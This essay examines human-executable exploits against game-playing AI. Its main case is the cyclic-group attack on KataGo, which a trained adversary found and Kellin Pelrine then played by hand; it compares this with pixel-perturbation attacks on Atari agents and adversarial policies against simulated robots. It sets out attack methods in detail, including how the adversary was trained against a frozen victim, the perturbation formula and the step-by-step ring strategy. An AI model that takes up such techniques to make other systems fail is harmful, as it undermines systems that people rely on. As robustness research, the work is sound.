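# What it shows about an AI's concepts when a person can play an exploit by hand

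## The Go exploit that people learned to play by hand

An exploit against an AI system is a repeatable way of making the system fail that does not depend on being better at the task overall. Many exploits require a computer. For example, making an image classifier mistake one object for another may require changing thousands of pixels by tiny, exact amounts. Other exploits are human-executable, meaning that a person can learn them from a few sentences of advice and then carry them out reliably without a machine's help.

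The central example is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. Yet people have beaten it repeatedly by leading it to form a large ring of stones around some of theirs and then capturing the ring. Someone with a few months' experience might well have saved the ring. KataGo may not have learned a concept that beginners have, it may compute the concept by a flawed rule, or the failure may reveal little about its concepts. Weighing these possibilities requires some knowledge of Go and of how KataGo works, and an exact account of who beat it and how.

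### The rules that matter

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones never move, and they leave the board only when captured. At the end, each side counts the points it occupies or encloses, White adds a few points as compensation for playing second, and the higher total wins.

Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a group, and each empty point next to the group is one of its liberties. A single stone in the open has four liberties. When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy group, every stone in that group comes off the board, so a player can capture even a group of forty stones in one move if it has only one liberty left.

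A group becomes permanently safe when it encloses two separate empty points, which players call eyes. Most versions of the rules forbid placing a stone where it would have no liberty, unless the move captures something. An attacker who has filled all the outside liberties can fill a single eye, because that move captures the group. The attacker can't fill either of two eyes, because the other eye stays open and the move captures nothing. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is dead, and players commonly leave dead stones on the board without capturing them.

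Dead stones can still recover if the enemy stones around them are at risk of capture. Suppose a black group and a white group are next to each other, neither has two eyes, and neither can escape. The player who fills the other group's liberties first captures it. Players call this a capturing race. In simple cases, the group with more liberties wins, and if the numbers are equal, the player whose turn it is wins.

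Most groups branch like a tree, but occasionally one forms a ring around enemy stones, which makes it a cyclic group. The rules treat a ring like any other group. It has liberties on the outside and perhaps some on the inside, it needs two eyes, and it is captured whole if the opponent fills all its liberties. The stones inside the ring look dead. But if the opponent builds a second wall around the outside, the ring has enemies on both sides and the players are in a capturing race, even if one of them hasn't noticed.

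### How KataGo chooses a move

David Wu released KataGo in 2019, and amateurs and professionals have since used it widely as a playing partner and for analysis. Its core is a neural network that takes a position as input and produces two main outputs. The policy output assigns each possible move a probability, a first guess at which moves are worth considering. The value output estimates the chance of winning from the position.

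The network can play by itself, but normally KataGo adds a tree search. Before each move it builds up a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time, and runs the network on each. The number of positions examined is the number of visits. From a position x in which it is KataGo's turn, the search steps to the move c with the highest score on this formula:

V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N(x) − 1) / (1 + N(c))

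V(c) is the average value estimate over the positions examined so far from c onwards, P(c) is the probability that the policy output gives to c, N is the number of positions examined from a given point onwards, and α is a constant. The first term steers the search towards moves that have looked good so far, and the second towards moves that the policy output favours but the search has examined little. At the opponent's turns, the search uses a mirrored version of the formula to pick the replies that look worst for KataGo. Once the search has used all its visits, KataGo plays, roughly speaking, the move it has examined most.

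Search corrects many of the network's errors. But except for finished games, all the judgements that go into the formula come from the network, so if the value output is wrong throughout a branch of the tree, the average for that branch will be wrong too.

The network learned from games that KataGo played against itself. Training adjusts the policy output towards the moves that the search favoured, and the value output towards the result of the game. The slightly stronger program then generates the next batch of games. Wu also supplied a few hand-built inputs, including one that marks stones that can be captured by a particular kind of forced chase, but most of the program's ability comes from this loop. Positions of a kind that doesn't arise in those games contribute nothing to training.

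In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate that KataGo's network alone plays at about the level of a weak professional. Beyond roughly 128 visits KataGo is superhuman, and at 512 its estimated rating is more than 600 points above that of the best human player, which corresponds to about 97 wins in 100 under the rating formula. The exact values are not reliable because they link together matches between several different programs. But the experiments below mostly use 4,096 visits or more, well above the superhuman threshold.

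### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo, the victim. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. Unlike an ordinary player, it could run the victim's network on any position and use the outputs, but it had no access to the network's weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least this much access.

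The adversary trained much as KataGo had, but it played against a frozen victim instead of a copy of itself, and it learned only from its own turns. An ordinary Go program's search assumes that the opponent will find good replies. When the adversary's search reached one of the victim's turns, it drew the reply from the victim's policy output. It could therefore find moves that work against KataGo but that a sound opponent would punish.

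The adversary began with random settings, so it would have lost every game against a strong KataGo and learned little. The team instead started it against an early, weak KataGo network and moved it on to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. They then raised the victim's search in steps to 131,072 visits. The first adversary trained had exploited a flaw in how KataGo passes, so the team blocked that exploit with a hard-coded rule and trained again, which produced the adversary discussed here.

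Training the adversary took about 2,223 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor, about 14% as much as the KataGo network it attacked, which took at least 15,881 days. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% as much computing as KataGo, won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary played about a million games in training, compared with 56.6 million for KataGo. Its network is also much smaller, and running it once takes roughly a forty-eighth of the arithmetic that KataGo's network needs.

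The strategy developed gradually. Wang and colleagues sampled games from the whole training run and had a Go expert on the team look for patterns. The expert could make out no plan in early wins against weak networks. At around 220 million training steps, the adversary was beating the full network without search by building up large victim groups with few liberties, some of them rings but most not. From about 270 million steps, it relied mainly on rings. It still struggled against a victim with search until nearly 500 million steps, when it began to build traps with more moves between KataGo's last chance to save itself and the capture. That distance averaged 6.4 moves in a sample of 25 wins by an earlier version over KataGo with 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves in 25 wins by the final version over KataGo with 10 million visits.

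### One game, move by move

The expert was Kellin Pelrine, a 6-dan player and co-author of the paper. The project's web page *Game analysis* has his commentary on a game he considers typical. KataGo played Black, with 1,600 visits per move and the patch against the passing flaw. The adversary, an earlier version trained for 498 million steps, played White.

White's opening is poor by normal standards. By move 9 KataGo's value estimate for itself is above 90%, and Pelrine agrees that a strong human playing Black would have a large advantage. At move 20 White starts a small square of four stones in one quadrant of the board, which by ordinary judgement is soon dead. Elsewhere White keeps to the second and third lines, near the edge, while Black gains influence over the rest of the centre. Pelrine suspects this helps White later, because KataGo tends not to answer moves in areas where it is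 already strong.

At move 74, White begins to use the apparently dead stones. Over the next hundred-plus moves, it surrounds Black's stones in the top left, and as it does, Black's group loops around and connects to itself. Wu has suggested that programs like KataGo misjudge such rings, which are very rare in normal play.

Black can still rescue the ring at any point before move 189, and would then win by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks any human of KataGo's normal strength would find the saving moves trivially, and that somebody who had played for a few months or less might find them too. KataGo plays elsewhere. White's move 189 closes the last way out, and White wins by 83.5 points after 109 more moves.

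KataGo's value estimate gives little warning in games of this type. It typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. In some games it swings back and forth first. *Game analysis* follows one such game, against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The estimate is 91% at move 248 and below 1% at move 250, then above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and below 1% at move 272. The capture comes on the next move. The adversary's estimates change slowly and are less extreme.

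Wang and colleagues also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In every one, it had built a ring or was one stone away from completing one. In four, White could have captured at once or on the following turn with correct play, but did not. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement. It may have detected the danger, but Wang and colleagues point out that most of the moves that saved it were ones a player with a big lead would make anyway to tidy up.

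### How often it works

The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo's network without search. With 4,096 visits a move, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games without the passing patch and 95.7% of 1,052 games with it. More search helped KataGo, but slowly. The adversary won 82% of 50 games against one million visits and 72% of 50 games against 10 million, which takes KataGo more than an hour a move on good consumer hardware. The estimates from 50 games are rough, and the 95% interval around 72% runs from about 58% to 84%. Even at the low end, the adversary would win most games while using 600 visits a move against KataGo's 10 million.

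Results on individual positions were also mixed. The team took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, went back to the last position in each where it could still win, and reran the search with more visits. At 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten. But in five positions from games it had lost at one million visits, it chose a losing move every time, even with a billion visits.

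The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is bad at Go and loses to novices. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice himself, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also had it play more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, where it settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. These results may understate how well it could play against people, because its search treated human opponents as if they were KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of the opponent would have helped much, because the adversary also did poorly against versions of KataGo other than those it had trained on.

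### Pelrine's games

After one program had found a weakness in another, Pelrine studied the records of the adversary's games and set about playing its strategy himself. According to the project's page *Human games*, he played without help from any program.

The paper outlines his method. First he places a group of stones and leads the program to close a ring around it. Then he surrounds the ring. Finally he makes its capture certain before the program defends. Throughout, he also has to secure enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

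His results come from several different matches, and summaries tend to run them together.

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a customised KataGo with a 9-dan rank on KGS | Normal games on KGS | 14 wins in 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Pelrine gives 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones | Won in every case |
| KataGo, with a newer network that Wu had trained for a tournament | 100,000 visits a move | Won |
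| Leela Zero, another open-source program | 100,000 visits a move | Won |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits a move | 6 wins in 9 |

The "greater than 90%" win rate on KGS that Wang and colleagues give covers the same games as the first line of this table, where Pelrine won 14 out of 15. JBXKata005 was the strongest program available to play on the server at the time. Pelrine captured the ring in the one game he lost to it, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. The paper reports that he beat each program at 100,000 visits but doesn't say how many attempts he made, so those games show that the exploit can work at that setting but not how often. Nine games are too few to tell whether Leela Zero resists the strategy better than KataGo does.

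The win over KataGo at 100,000 visits followed the outline closely. By move 36 Pelrine, playing White, had his inner group in place in the upper right. By move 95 he had made filling the gap in the ring Black's best move, so KataGo completed the trap by playing well. By move 122 he had encircled the ring. At move 210 none of Black's stones in that corner could escape, and KataGo resigned.

In the nine-stone handicap game, the program began with those stones on the board and Pelrine with none. According to the paper, a human professional with such a start would win practically every time against any opponent, human or machine. Pelrine's inner group was among enemy stones from the start. By move 141 he had closed a wall around the ring, but it had so many defects that the program could easily have made its group safe or captured key stones. The program did neither and resigned at move 227.

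Pelrine was unusually well prepared, because he was an expert player and had spent a good deal of time analysing the adversary for the paper. The case that the exploit is a general rule people can learn therefore depends partly on others who have done the same. Wang and colleagues report that other players have independently used the strategy to beat KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. These programs come from different developers, and the machine adversary beat two of them, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, only occasionally. Wu confirmed the weakness in KataGo, and in December 2022 its developers began to train it on such positions.

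People learned the exploit only after Wang and colleagues' adversary had found it. KataGo had been in wide public use since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had taken advantage of the weakness before then.

### A win by ordinary strength

Pelrine beat KataGo with an exploit, but a person has also beaten it by playing Go well. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against it in Seoul by two games to one, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). The match marked the tenth anniversary of Lee Sedol's defeat by the program AlphaGo. Shin received a two-stone handicap, whereas Lee had played on even terms.

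Lantz explains in *go lives* that two stones amount to about one extra move at the start, because Black normally moves first anyway, and he calls the advantage slight. It is worth about 18 points. Shin chose the two-stone handicap himself. In *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Son quotes him as saying that people cannot beat AI in an even game and that three stones would have made him the favourite. Shin told the Korean reporter 박, in *인류 최강 신진서, '2점 접바둑'으로 '최강 AI' 이길까*, that he had not won a single game against AI at two stones before the invitation came. An official of the Korea Baduk Association said that other professionals lose to KataGo at three stones and sometimes at four.

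The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to play every move within 20 seconds on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that KataGo can weigh 26,000 variations in that time. If a variation here means a visit, KataGo was searching about a quarter as much as in Pelrine's game at 100,000 visits, but still far more than it needs to outplay any human.

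Shin lost the first game on 17 July, resigning after 245 moves. KataGo's second move was unusual, and he said afterwards that it made a month of preparation useless. He won the second game on 19 July by 4.5 points after 290 moves, and the third on 21 July by 11.5 points after 221.

His plan was to avoid fights and protect his lead. Before the match he put his chances of winning a game below 10% if it was decided by fighting in the middle stage, and at 60 to 70% or better if he could reach the endgame. In the third game he built a large territory from the upper side of the board into the centre, and he accepted a small loss in the upper right to keep the position simple. He departed from the plan once in the second game, when he cut a large white group in the centre in two at move 102, and he came out of the fight ahead.

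These newspaper accounts are not full analyses of the games, but none of them mentions a cyclic group, and the scores also suggest that Shin did not win by capturing one. When the adversary captures a ring, it usually wins by a large margin, such as the 83.5 points in the game that Pelrine annotated. Shin started each game about 18.5 points ahead and won the second and third games by 4.5 and 11.5 points, so KataGo gained about 14 points on him in the second and 7 in the third. KataGo outplayed the best human player even in the games it lost, and Shin won only because of his head start. He said that he could not be confident of beating it consistently on the same terms.

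Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, gave a program related to KataGo a nine-stone handicap on KGS and won. The two cases differ in hardware, time limits and program version, so the gap between Shin taking two stones and Pelrine giving nine is not a precise measurement. But the gap is far too large for skill at Go to explain, so the explanation has to lie in how KataGo treats rings. In ordinary positions, the program handles liberties, eyes and capturing races well enough to beat every professional. In positions with these rings, it rated a win as almost certain while failing to make a rescue that a beginner might have found, and a person could learn to cause this failure by studying examples.

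## What separates an exploit a person can execute from one that needs a machine

An exploit can be within human reach in four ways. A person may be able to find it without a computer search, understand it well enough to state a rule for it, verify from the result that the system made a mistake, or execute it, meaning reliably cause the failure through their own actions. A person may be able to do some of these without the others.

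A machine found the cyclic exploit, but Pelrine understood it from game records, anyone who knows the rule of capture can verify that KataGo blundered, and several people have executed it.

How hard an exploit is to find is a poor guide to whether a person can understand or execute it, because finding one depends so much on how many things one can try. The adversary needed about a million games to find a strategy that can be explained in a few sentences. In its early wins against weak networks, the team's expert could see no plan. Anyone could verify that the networks had gone wrong, but nobody could state a rule for repeating the result.

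### Tolerance

People follow rules imprecisely, so whether a person can execute an exploit depends on how much imprecision it tolerates. Suppose that at each step there is a fixed probability that the person takes a different step that fits the same description as the intended one. The exploit's tolerance is the probability that it still succeeds.

Take an exploit with 100 steps and a person who gets each step exactly right 98% of the time. If a single slip ruins the attempt, the chance of success is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13%. Now suppose that only one slip in twenty does any harm. Loose play then spoils one step in a thousand, and the chance of success is 0.999 to the power of 100, about 90%. In general, with n steps, a slip rate e and a share s of slips that are fatal, the chance is

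(1 − e·s)ⁿ

The gap widens quickly as the person makes more mistakes. At 90% accuracy, the exact exploit works about once in 38,000 attempts, while the tolerant one still works 61% of the time. These figures are illustrative, because they assume that slips are independent and that the player can't repair them. In practice, a Go player often can, especially when the opponent isn't responding to the danger.

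Tolerance also depends on the description. If an instruction names one exact point on the board, no other move fits it, so the measure is uninformative. The measure is useful for descriptions that a person could remember and apply, such as "add to the wall around the ring". For a language model, the corresponding test would be to reword a prompt while keeping its meaning.

To measure directly how much the cyclic exploit depends on exact moves, researchers could take winning games, replace some of the attacker's moves with others that serve the same purpose, and count how many games the attacker still wins. Pelrine's games are indirect evidence that the count would be high. In his win over Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, he passed up a safe connection at move 95 to start surrounding the ring. He had completed the encirclement by move 156, but the program could still have saved the ring by capturing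 one of the surrounding groups. It didn't, and resigned at move 199. In one of his games on KGS, he had only a loose wall around the ring at move 133. By move 189 the ring was beyond saving, although it still had several liberties, and the program played on until move 237. Wang and colleagues picked these games as illustrations, so the games don't show how often such loose play wins, but a strategy that needed exact moves would not have won them.

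### When people cannot carry out the steps

Input perturbations lie at the other end of the scale. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked programs that play four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the programs with three different learning algorithms and averaged each result over ten runs. A program's input was the last four frames of the game, each a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, which makes 28,224 numbers in all. For each of these numbers, the team calculated whether a small increase or a small decrease would do more to turn the program away from the action it preferred. They then moved every number by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

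η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here η is the change to the input, J measures how far the program's output departs from its preferred action, and ∇ₓJ is how fast J rises as each pixel's value increases. In many cases, an ε of 0.001 cut the program's score by half or more. A person could not see or paint a change this small, and saving the frame as an ordinary 8-bit image would erase it, because the 256 brightness levels in such an image are about 0.004 apart.

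A few wrong pixels barely weaken the attack, because the method treats the network as roughly linear over small changes. If the output is a weighted sum of the pixels with weights wᵢ, the full perturbation shifts it by ε·Σ|wᵢ|. An attacker who chooses the direction at random for a fraction q of the pixels still gets, on average, (1 − q) of that shift, so guessing at 2% of the pixels loses only about 2% of the effect. A person fails because any instruction they could follow, such as "make each pixel very slightly lighter or darker", doesn't give the direction for any of the 28,224 numbers. They have to guess every one, so q is 1 and the average effect is zero.

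Huang and colleagues also tried a version that changes a few pixels by large amounts. In one example from Pong, the best change of this type drew a fake ball below the real one, and the program missed the real ball. A person can understand that exploit at a glance. For most combinations of game and algorithm, a perturbation of this type calculated for one program did almost as much harm to a program trained with a different algorithm, while the fainter, spread-out perturbations lost more of their effect. A person could plausibly learn to place fake balls by eye, but they would have to write directly to the program's input, which an opposing player can't do. That obstacle is a lack of access, so it isn't evidence about what the program has learned.

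An opponent that can't directly alter a system's inputs can still influence them by how it moves. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries for 20 million time steps against simulated robots that were no longer learning. These robots had learned contact sports by playing against each other for at least 680 million time steps. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of games. The adversary won 86%, although it never stood up and just lay on the ground in contorted positions.

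The team then blinded the runner to its opponent by replacing the part of its input that gives the blocker's position with a constant value typical of the start of a game. The blinded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time. It did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of games instead of 47%, so the information was useful in ordinary play. Blinding the runner would not have helped if the adversary had been winning by physically getting in the way, so the adversary was winning through what the runner observed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the runner may depend on non-robust features, which help it against normal opponents but which an opponent can easily manipulate.

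Two other opponents give a rough idea of how much the exploit can vary and still work. One moved its joints at random and the other went limp. The victim had seen neither behavior in training, yet each opponent won less than 1% of games in the running game and in sumo wrestling. They won 30% to 50% of penalty shootouts, where the goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker fails to score. Lying down and behaving strangely is therefore not enough to stop the runner. The adversary had found particular positions of a body with about two dozen joint values, and a person watching the videos could not easily say how those positions differ from other ways of lying on the floor.

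Other adversaries in the same study followed plans that are easier to put into words. In sumo, where a player who falls over loses at once, one adversary knelt in a stable position in the middle of the ring, and one of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims, against whom normal opponents did better. When the researchers retrained the runner against its original adversary and then trained a new adversary against it, the new one lay flat and tripped the runner. A person could probably learn to kneel or to be something to trip over. The same training method can thus produce exploits that differ widely in how easily a person could execute them, so knowing that a machine found an exploit isn't enough to tell whether a person could use it.

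In one case from Go, people can verify the error but can't bring it about. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that made no difference to the outcome. In their Go experiments, the stones had to lie inside territory that already belonged to one side, and a reference program with 800 visits had to estimate almost the same chance of winning with and without them. Because the added stones might mislead the reference program too, the team gave it the best move from the original position as a hint. They then looked for positions where the target program chose a good move without the added stones and a much worse one with them.

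By adding two stones, researchers could make KataGo at 50 visits play a losing move in 58% of the games they took from AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program that learned by playing itself. In one position, KataGo as Black had been about to capture a large group of white stones. After the researchers added two stones in remote spots, it saved four of its own stones instead and let the white stones live. Amateur players who were shown such examples agreed in 90% of cases that the move was obviously inferior.

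The players could see that the added stones were meaningless, so they had no basis for choosing which ones to add, and a computer had to search for them. A player also couldn't add them in a real game. The two-stone version adds one stone of each colour, so KataGo would have to place one of them itself. In the one-stone version, one side passes while the other adds a stone, so KataGo wastes a turn whichever side it is on. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. They also point out that the network's input includes recent moves, so the altered record shows KataGo having just chosen a poor move. They estimate that KataGo needs more than 50 visits to become superhuman, though Lan and colleagues note that another program, MuZero, was already superhuman at 50. These are good reasons to discount the result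 as a threat, but KataGo still makes an error that an amateur can recognise on the board.

### Simplicity and the passing exploit

An exploit can be very easy to carry out and still reveal little about the program's grasp of the game, just as an exploit that needs a machine can involve errors that any amateur sees. The best example of an easy but uninformative exploit is the one Wang and colleagues' first adversary used.

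This adversary secured one corner of the board and left some stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo, far ahead by any normal judgement, passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and won because of how the game was scored. When two people finish a game, they agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The Tromp-Taylor rules, which programs commonly use, have no such step, and an empty area that touches stones of both colours counts for neither player. Wang and colleagues used a version that removes dead stones only where the surrounding groups are provably safe. KataGo had not made its groups safe to that standard, so the stray stones stayed on the board and most of its territory did not count.

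This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted an average winning margin of 134.5 points, but one move later it lost by an average of 86 points.

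Lan and colleagues dismissed the result, arguing that people don't decide a game by counting the board with dead stones still on it, and that KataGo had won by a realistic judgement. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was configured to use. They had switched off the optional features that make it behave more like a human player at the end of a game, and no other set of rules was more common in its training. KataGo's developer estimated that these rules made up a few per cent of the training data, or perhaps 10% or 20% if one ignores differences that don't matter here.

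KataGo made a large mistake under the rules in force, but it rated the stray stones as dead, as a good player would. Its error was about whether the rules would remove them without a capture. That is a gap of a kind, but it concerns a convention that varies between rule sets, and it gives no reason to doubt that KataGo can tell living stones from dead ones. The exploit also fades quickly with search. At 8 visits the adversary won 15% of games, or 88% if it modelled KataGo's search accurately. At 16 visits the more accurate version won only 8%, and at 32 neither version could exploit KataGo. This is probably because the losing count is only a pass or two away, so even a small search reaches the finished game and scores it exactly. With a ring, the capture is many moves away, and the search has to rely on the network's mistaken judgement of the positions in between.

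Some versions of the exploit need no skill. Wang and colleagues wrote a short script called Edge that plays random legal moves as close to the edge of the board as it can and passes when passing would win. It beat KataGo in 45% of the games in which KataGo played Black without search. An older KataGo network without search lost every game to Edge and every game to a script that played random legal moves anywhere. Any legal move fits the second script's instruction, so a person following it could not choose a wrong move.

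These wins were usually narrow. Most depended on White's 6.5 points of compensation, and the scripts almost never won as Black. They stopped working once KataGo had four visits a move, and the patch that prevents early passing was enough to defeat Edge and the random script even without search. A child could carry out either script, so ease of execution can't by itself show that a program lacks a concept. What the program gets wrong also matters. In the passing games it misjudges when to stop playing, and in the ring games it misjudges whether stones will be captured, which is the central question of Go.

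### From one program to another

If an exploit is a general rule, it should also work against other opponents. Wang and colleagues ran their cyclic adversary, with no further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which had up to 40,000 visits a move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which had 80,000. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found a similar win rate, 2.5%, against a Go program they had built on a different type of network. The adversary loses to novices, so any wins against such opponents are remarkable, but they are rare compared with its 72% to 100% win rate against the KataGo network it had trained against.

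Pelrine won 6 of his 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. The samples are small. The 95% intervals for the win rates are about 3% to 12% for the adversary against Leela Zero, 1% to 8% for the adversary against ELF OpenGo, and 30% to 93% for Pelrine against Leela Zero. The adversary's two intervals overlap, so we can't tell which program resists it better. Pelrine's advantage over the adversary is too large to be chance, but Leela Zero had up to ten times as many visits in the adversary's games, so the conditions were not equal.

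One explanation for the difference is that Pelrine had a general plan and the adversary did not. The adversary's search models every opponent as KataGo, so its predictions were often wrong against Leela Zero. Pelrine had extracted the plan (inner group, ring, outer wall) and could adapt it to whatever the program did. Another explanation is that Pelrine is much better at Go. Against any opponent, a 6-dan player defends the rest of the board and completes the capture far more reliably than the adversary, which plays at a beginner's strength. To separate these explanations, weaker players would have to learn the plan and play many games against several programs under the same conditions. Until then, Pelrine's success is good evidence that these programs share the weakness, but weaker evidence about how little skill it takes to exploit it.

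### Could an ordinary player have avoided the error?

Tseng and colleagues propose a test in which a person plays for the program instead of against it. A hypothetical observer who knows everything about a game in progress can, at any point, ask a person of ordinary skill to make some of the program's decisions. The program is human-robust if there is no point at which the person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result than the program would have got alone.

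In this definition, "ordinary skill" is a patent-law term for normal competence in a field, without genius. The observer chooses the moment because otherwise the person would have to foresee the program's failures or outplay it throughout, and nobody can outplay KataGo throughout. "Consistently" rules out lucky guesses. In Go, the natural standard for a "substantially better" result is winning a game that the program would lose. The test must specify a set of opponents, because otherwise the set could include one that resigns as soon as it detects a human player, and no program could pass.

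The word "intentionally" matters because a player can escape the danger without understanding it. Beginners often waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, which happens to prevent those stones from causing trouble later. They would lose this protection as they improved. Wang and colleagues suspect that something similar protected a very early, weak KataGo network. As their adversary got better at beating the strong network, it won less often against the weak one. The expert who studied the games thought the weak network had not detected the traps and survived because it made so many needless defensive moves.

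KataGo and its descendants can lose to the cyclic attacks that Tseng and colleagues studied, but a person who took over could capture the attacker's small group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. That group has few liberties and no means of defence. The researchers conclude that an amateur could defend correctly "virtually 100% of the time". They judged this from the positions rather than measuring it in a trial, but the moves are elementary enough to make it credible.

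The two tests can give opposite results. No person can perturb thousands of pixels by hand, yet a person asked to take over from the Atari program would keep playing as if nothing had happened. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that image classifiers vulnerable to such perturbations probably aren't human-robust, though they add that researchers are still studying how much tiny changes affect people. The positions with added stones also count against KataGo's human-robustness because amateurs could identify the bad moves, even though no player could have created those positions in a game.

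The defender's test bears on concepts more directly because it gives the person and the program the same problem. Having a concept here means being able to sort cases, including unfamiliar ones, by the relevant property. If an ordinary player sees that a ring is about to be captured, while KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 99% in the same position, the player has sorted the case correctly and KataGo hasn't. The attacker's test also depends on other things, such as whether the attacker has access to the input, how steady their hand is, how many steps they must get right and how good they are at the rest of the game.

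One weakness of this test is that asking a player to take over warns them to look for danger, and KataGo gets no such warning. A fair version would also ask the player to take over at many harmless moments and check whether they still picked out the dangerous ones. A person may also avoid an error for reasons unrelated to concepts. Someone may ignore a pixel perturbation in Pong only because they can't see it, which doesn't show that they have a better concept of a ball. This is less of a problem in Go, because the player and the program are both given the position of every stone.

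A person executing an exploit provides evidence that the defender's test can't. A single failing position may be an isolated accident, since any network is bound to be wrong on many boards. But Pelrine can reach a failure from an empty board, by different routes, against several programs and with gaps in his walls, so the failing positions must form a large family that a short description can identify.

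## The case that a teachable exploit reveals a missing concept

Before anyone beat KataGo this way, researchers had good reason to think it had some weakness. They had known for years that tiny perturbations fool image classifiers, and they had seen a simulated runner lose to an opponent lying on the floor. They had much less reason to expect a weakness that a person could learn to use. A Go player described the surprise in *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2023. The player had assumed that any program able to beat KataGo must be very strong at Go, and that no person could copy what it did.

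The case for a missing concept starts from how hard it is to believe that an amateur could learn a sequence of moves from a few sentences and then use it to beat one strong human player after another. People who think that adversarial failures reveal little about neural networks often reply that humans might fail in the same way. Some bizarre sequence might indeed make a particular professional collapse, and nobody can search for one by playing that professional millions of times and wiping their memory between games. But a weakness that many strong players share and an amateur can easily learn to exploit is less plausible. If people have no such weakness, which is disputed, then they have something that KataGo lacks.

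### What might be missing

The obvious candidates for the missing concept are the basic ideas of Go, such as liberties. Suppose two groups are in a simple capturing race, one with 21 liberties and the other with 20. A player who understands liberties can count them to tell who will win, while a program that relied on search alone would have to look about 40 moves ahead. Players learn concepts like this early, and use them to judge positions they could never work out move by move.

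*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes its author's improvement at Go as largely a matter of recognising liberties, living groups and dead groups. Go has few concepts, so the author had been "utterly certain" that AlphaGo and its successors had learned these robustly.

Tseng and colleagues write that the best Go programs, even after training on many examples, "fail to represent a feature" that amateurs learn easily, namely cyclic shapes. They also point out that people understand the attack well enough to tell novices how to defend against it. The same short description therefore helps an attacker know what to build and a defender know what to watch for.

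Lacking a concept of liberties would be a different failing from lacking a concept of rings. A beginner can save a ring without having a concept of rings, because the ordinary rules of capture apply to it. A program needs to treat rings specially only if its usual way of judging groups fails on them. So even if the program lacks a concept of rings, something must also be wrong with how it judges liberties or safety, though it judges both extremely well in ordinary positions. Tseng and colleagues infer what the programs fail to represent from how they play, but the same play would be consistent with either failing.

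### What Marcus and Russell concluded

After the Financial Times reported Pelrine's wins on 17 February 2023, Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent sceptic about current AI, leaned towards the missing-concept view. In *David beats Go-liath*, he writes that he had always wondered whether AlphaGo deeply understood Go or relied partly on huge amounts of data. He concludes that the "deep" in deep learning refers to the number of layers in a network, not to "conceptual depth". But he doesn't name a concept that KataGo lacks. His more exact claim is that we can never be sure such systems will extend what they know to new circumstances, which would also be true of a system that had the right concepts but applied them unreliably.

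Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the paper on the adversary, told the Financial Times that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines", as quoted by Marcus. According to Thubron, in *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI*, Russell also said that the systems are limited by what they are trained on. He didn't mention concepts in his published remarks.

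Russell explained his reasoning more fully that July in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a US Senate subcommittee. He said that adversarial images are in some sense "unnatural", whereas the Go exploit is a legal style of play that would give a human opponent no trouble. He concluded that superhuman performance may sometimes be illusory, because systems may fail to generalise to situations unlike their training data. This conclusion concerns where the failure occurs, and is compatible with more than one cause. A program could fail in unfamiliar positions because it never learned the concept, or because it learned a version that works only in familiar ones.

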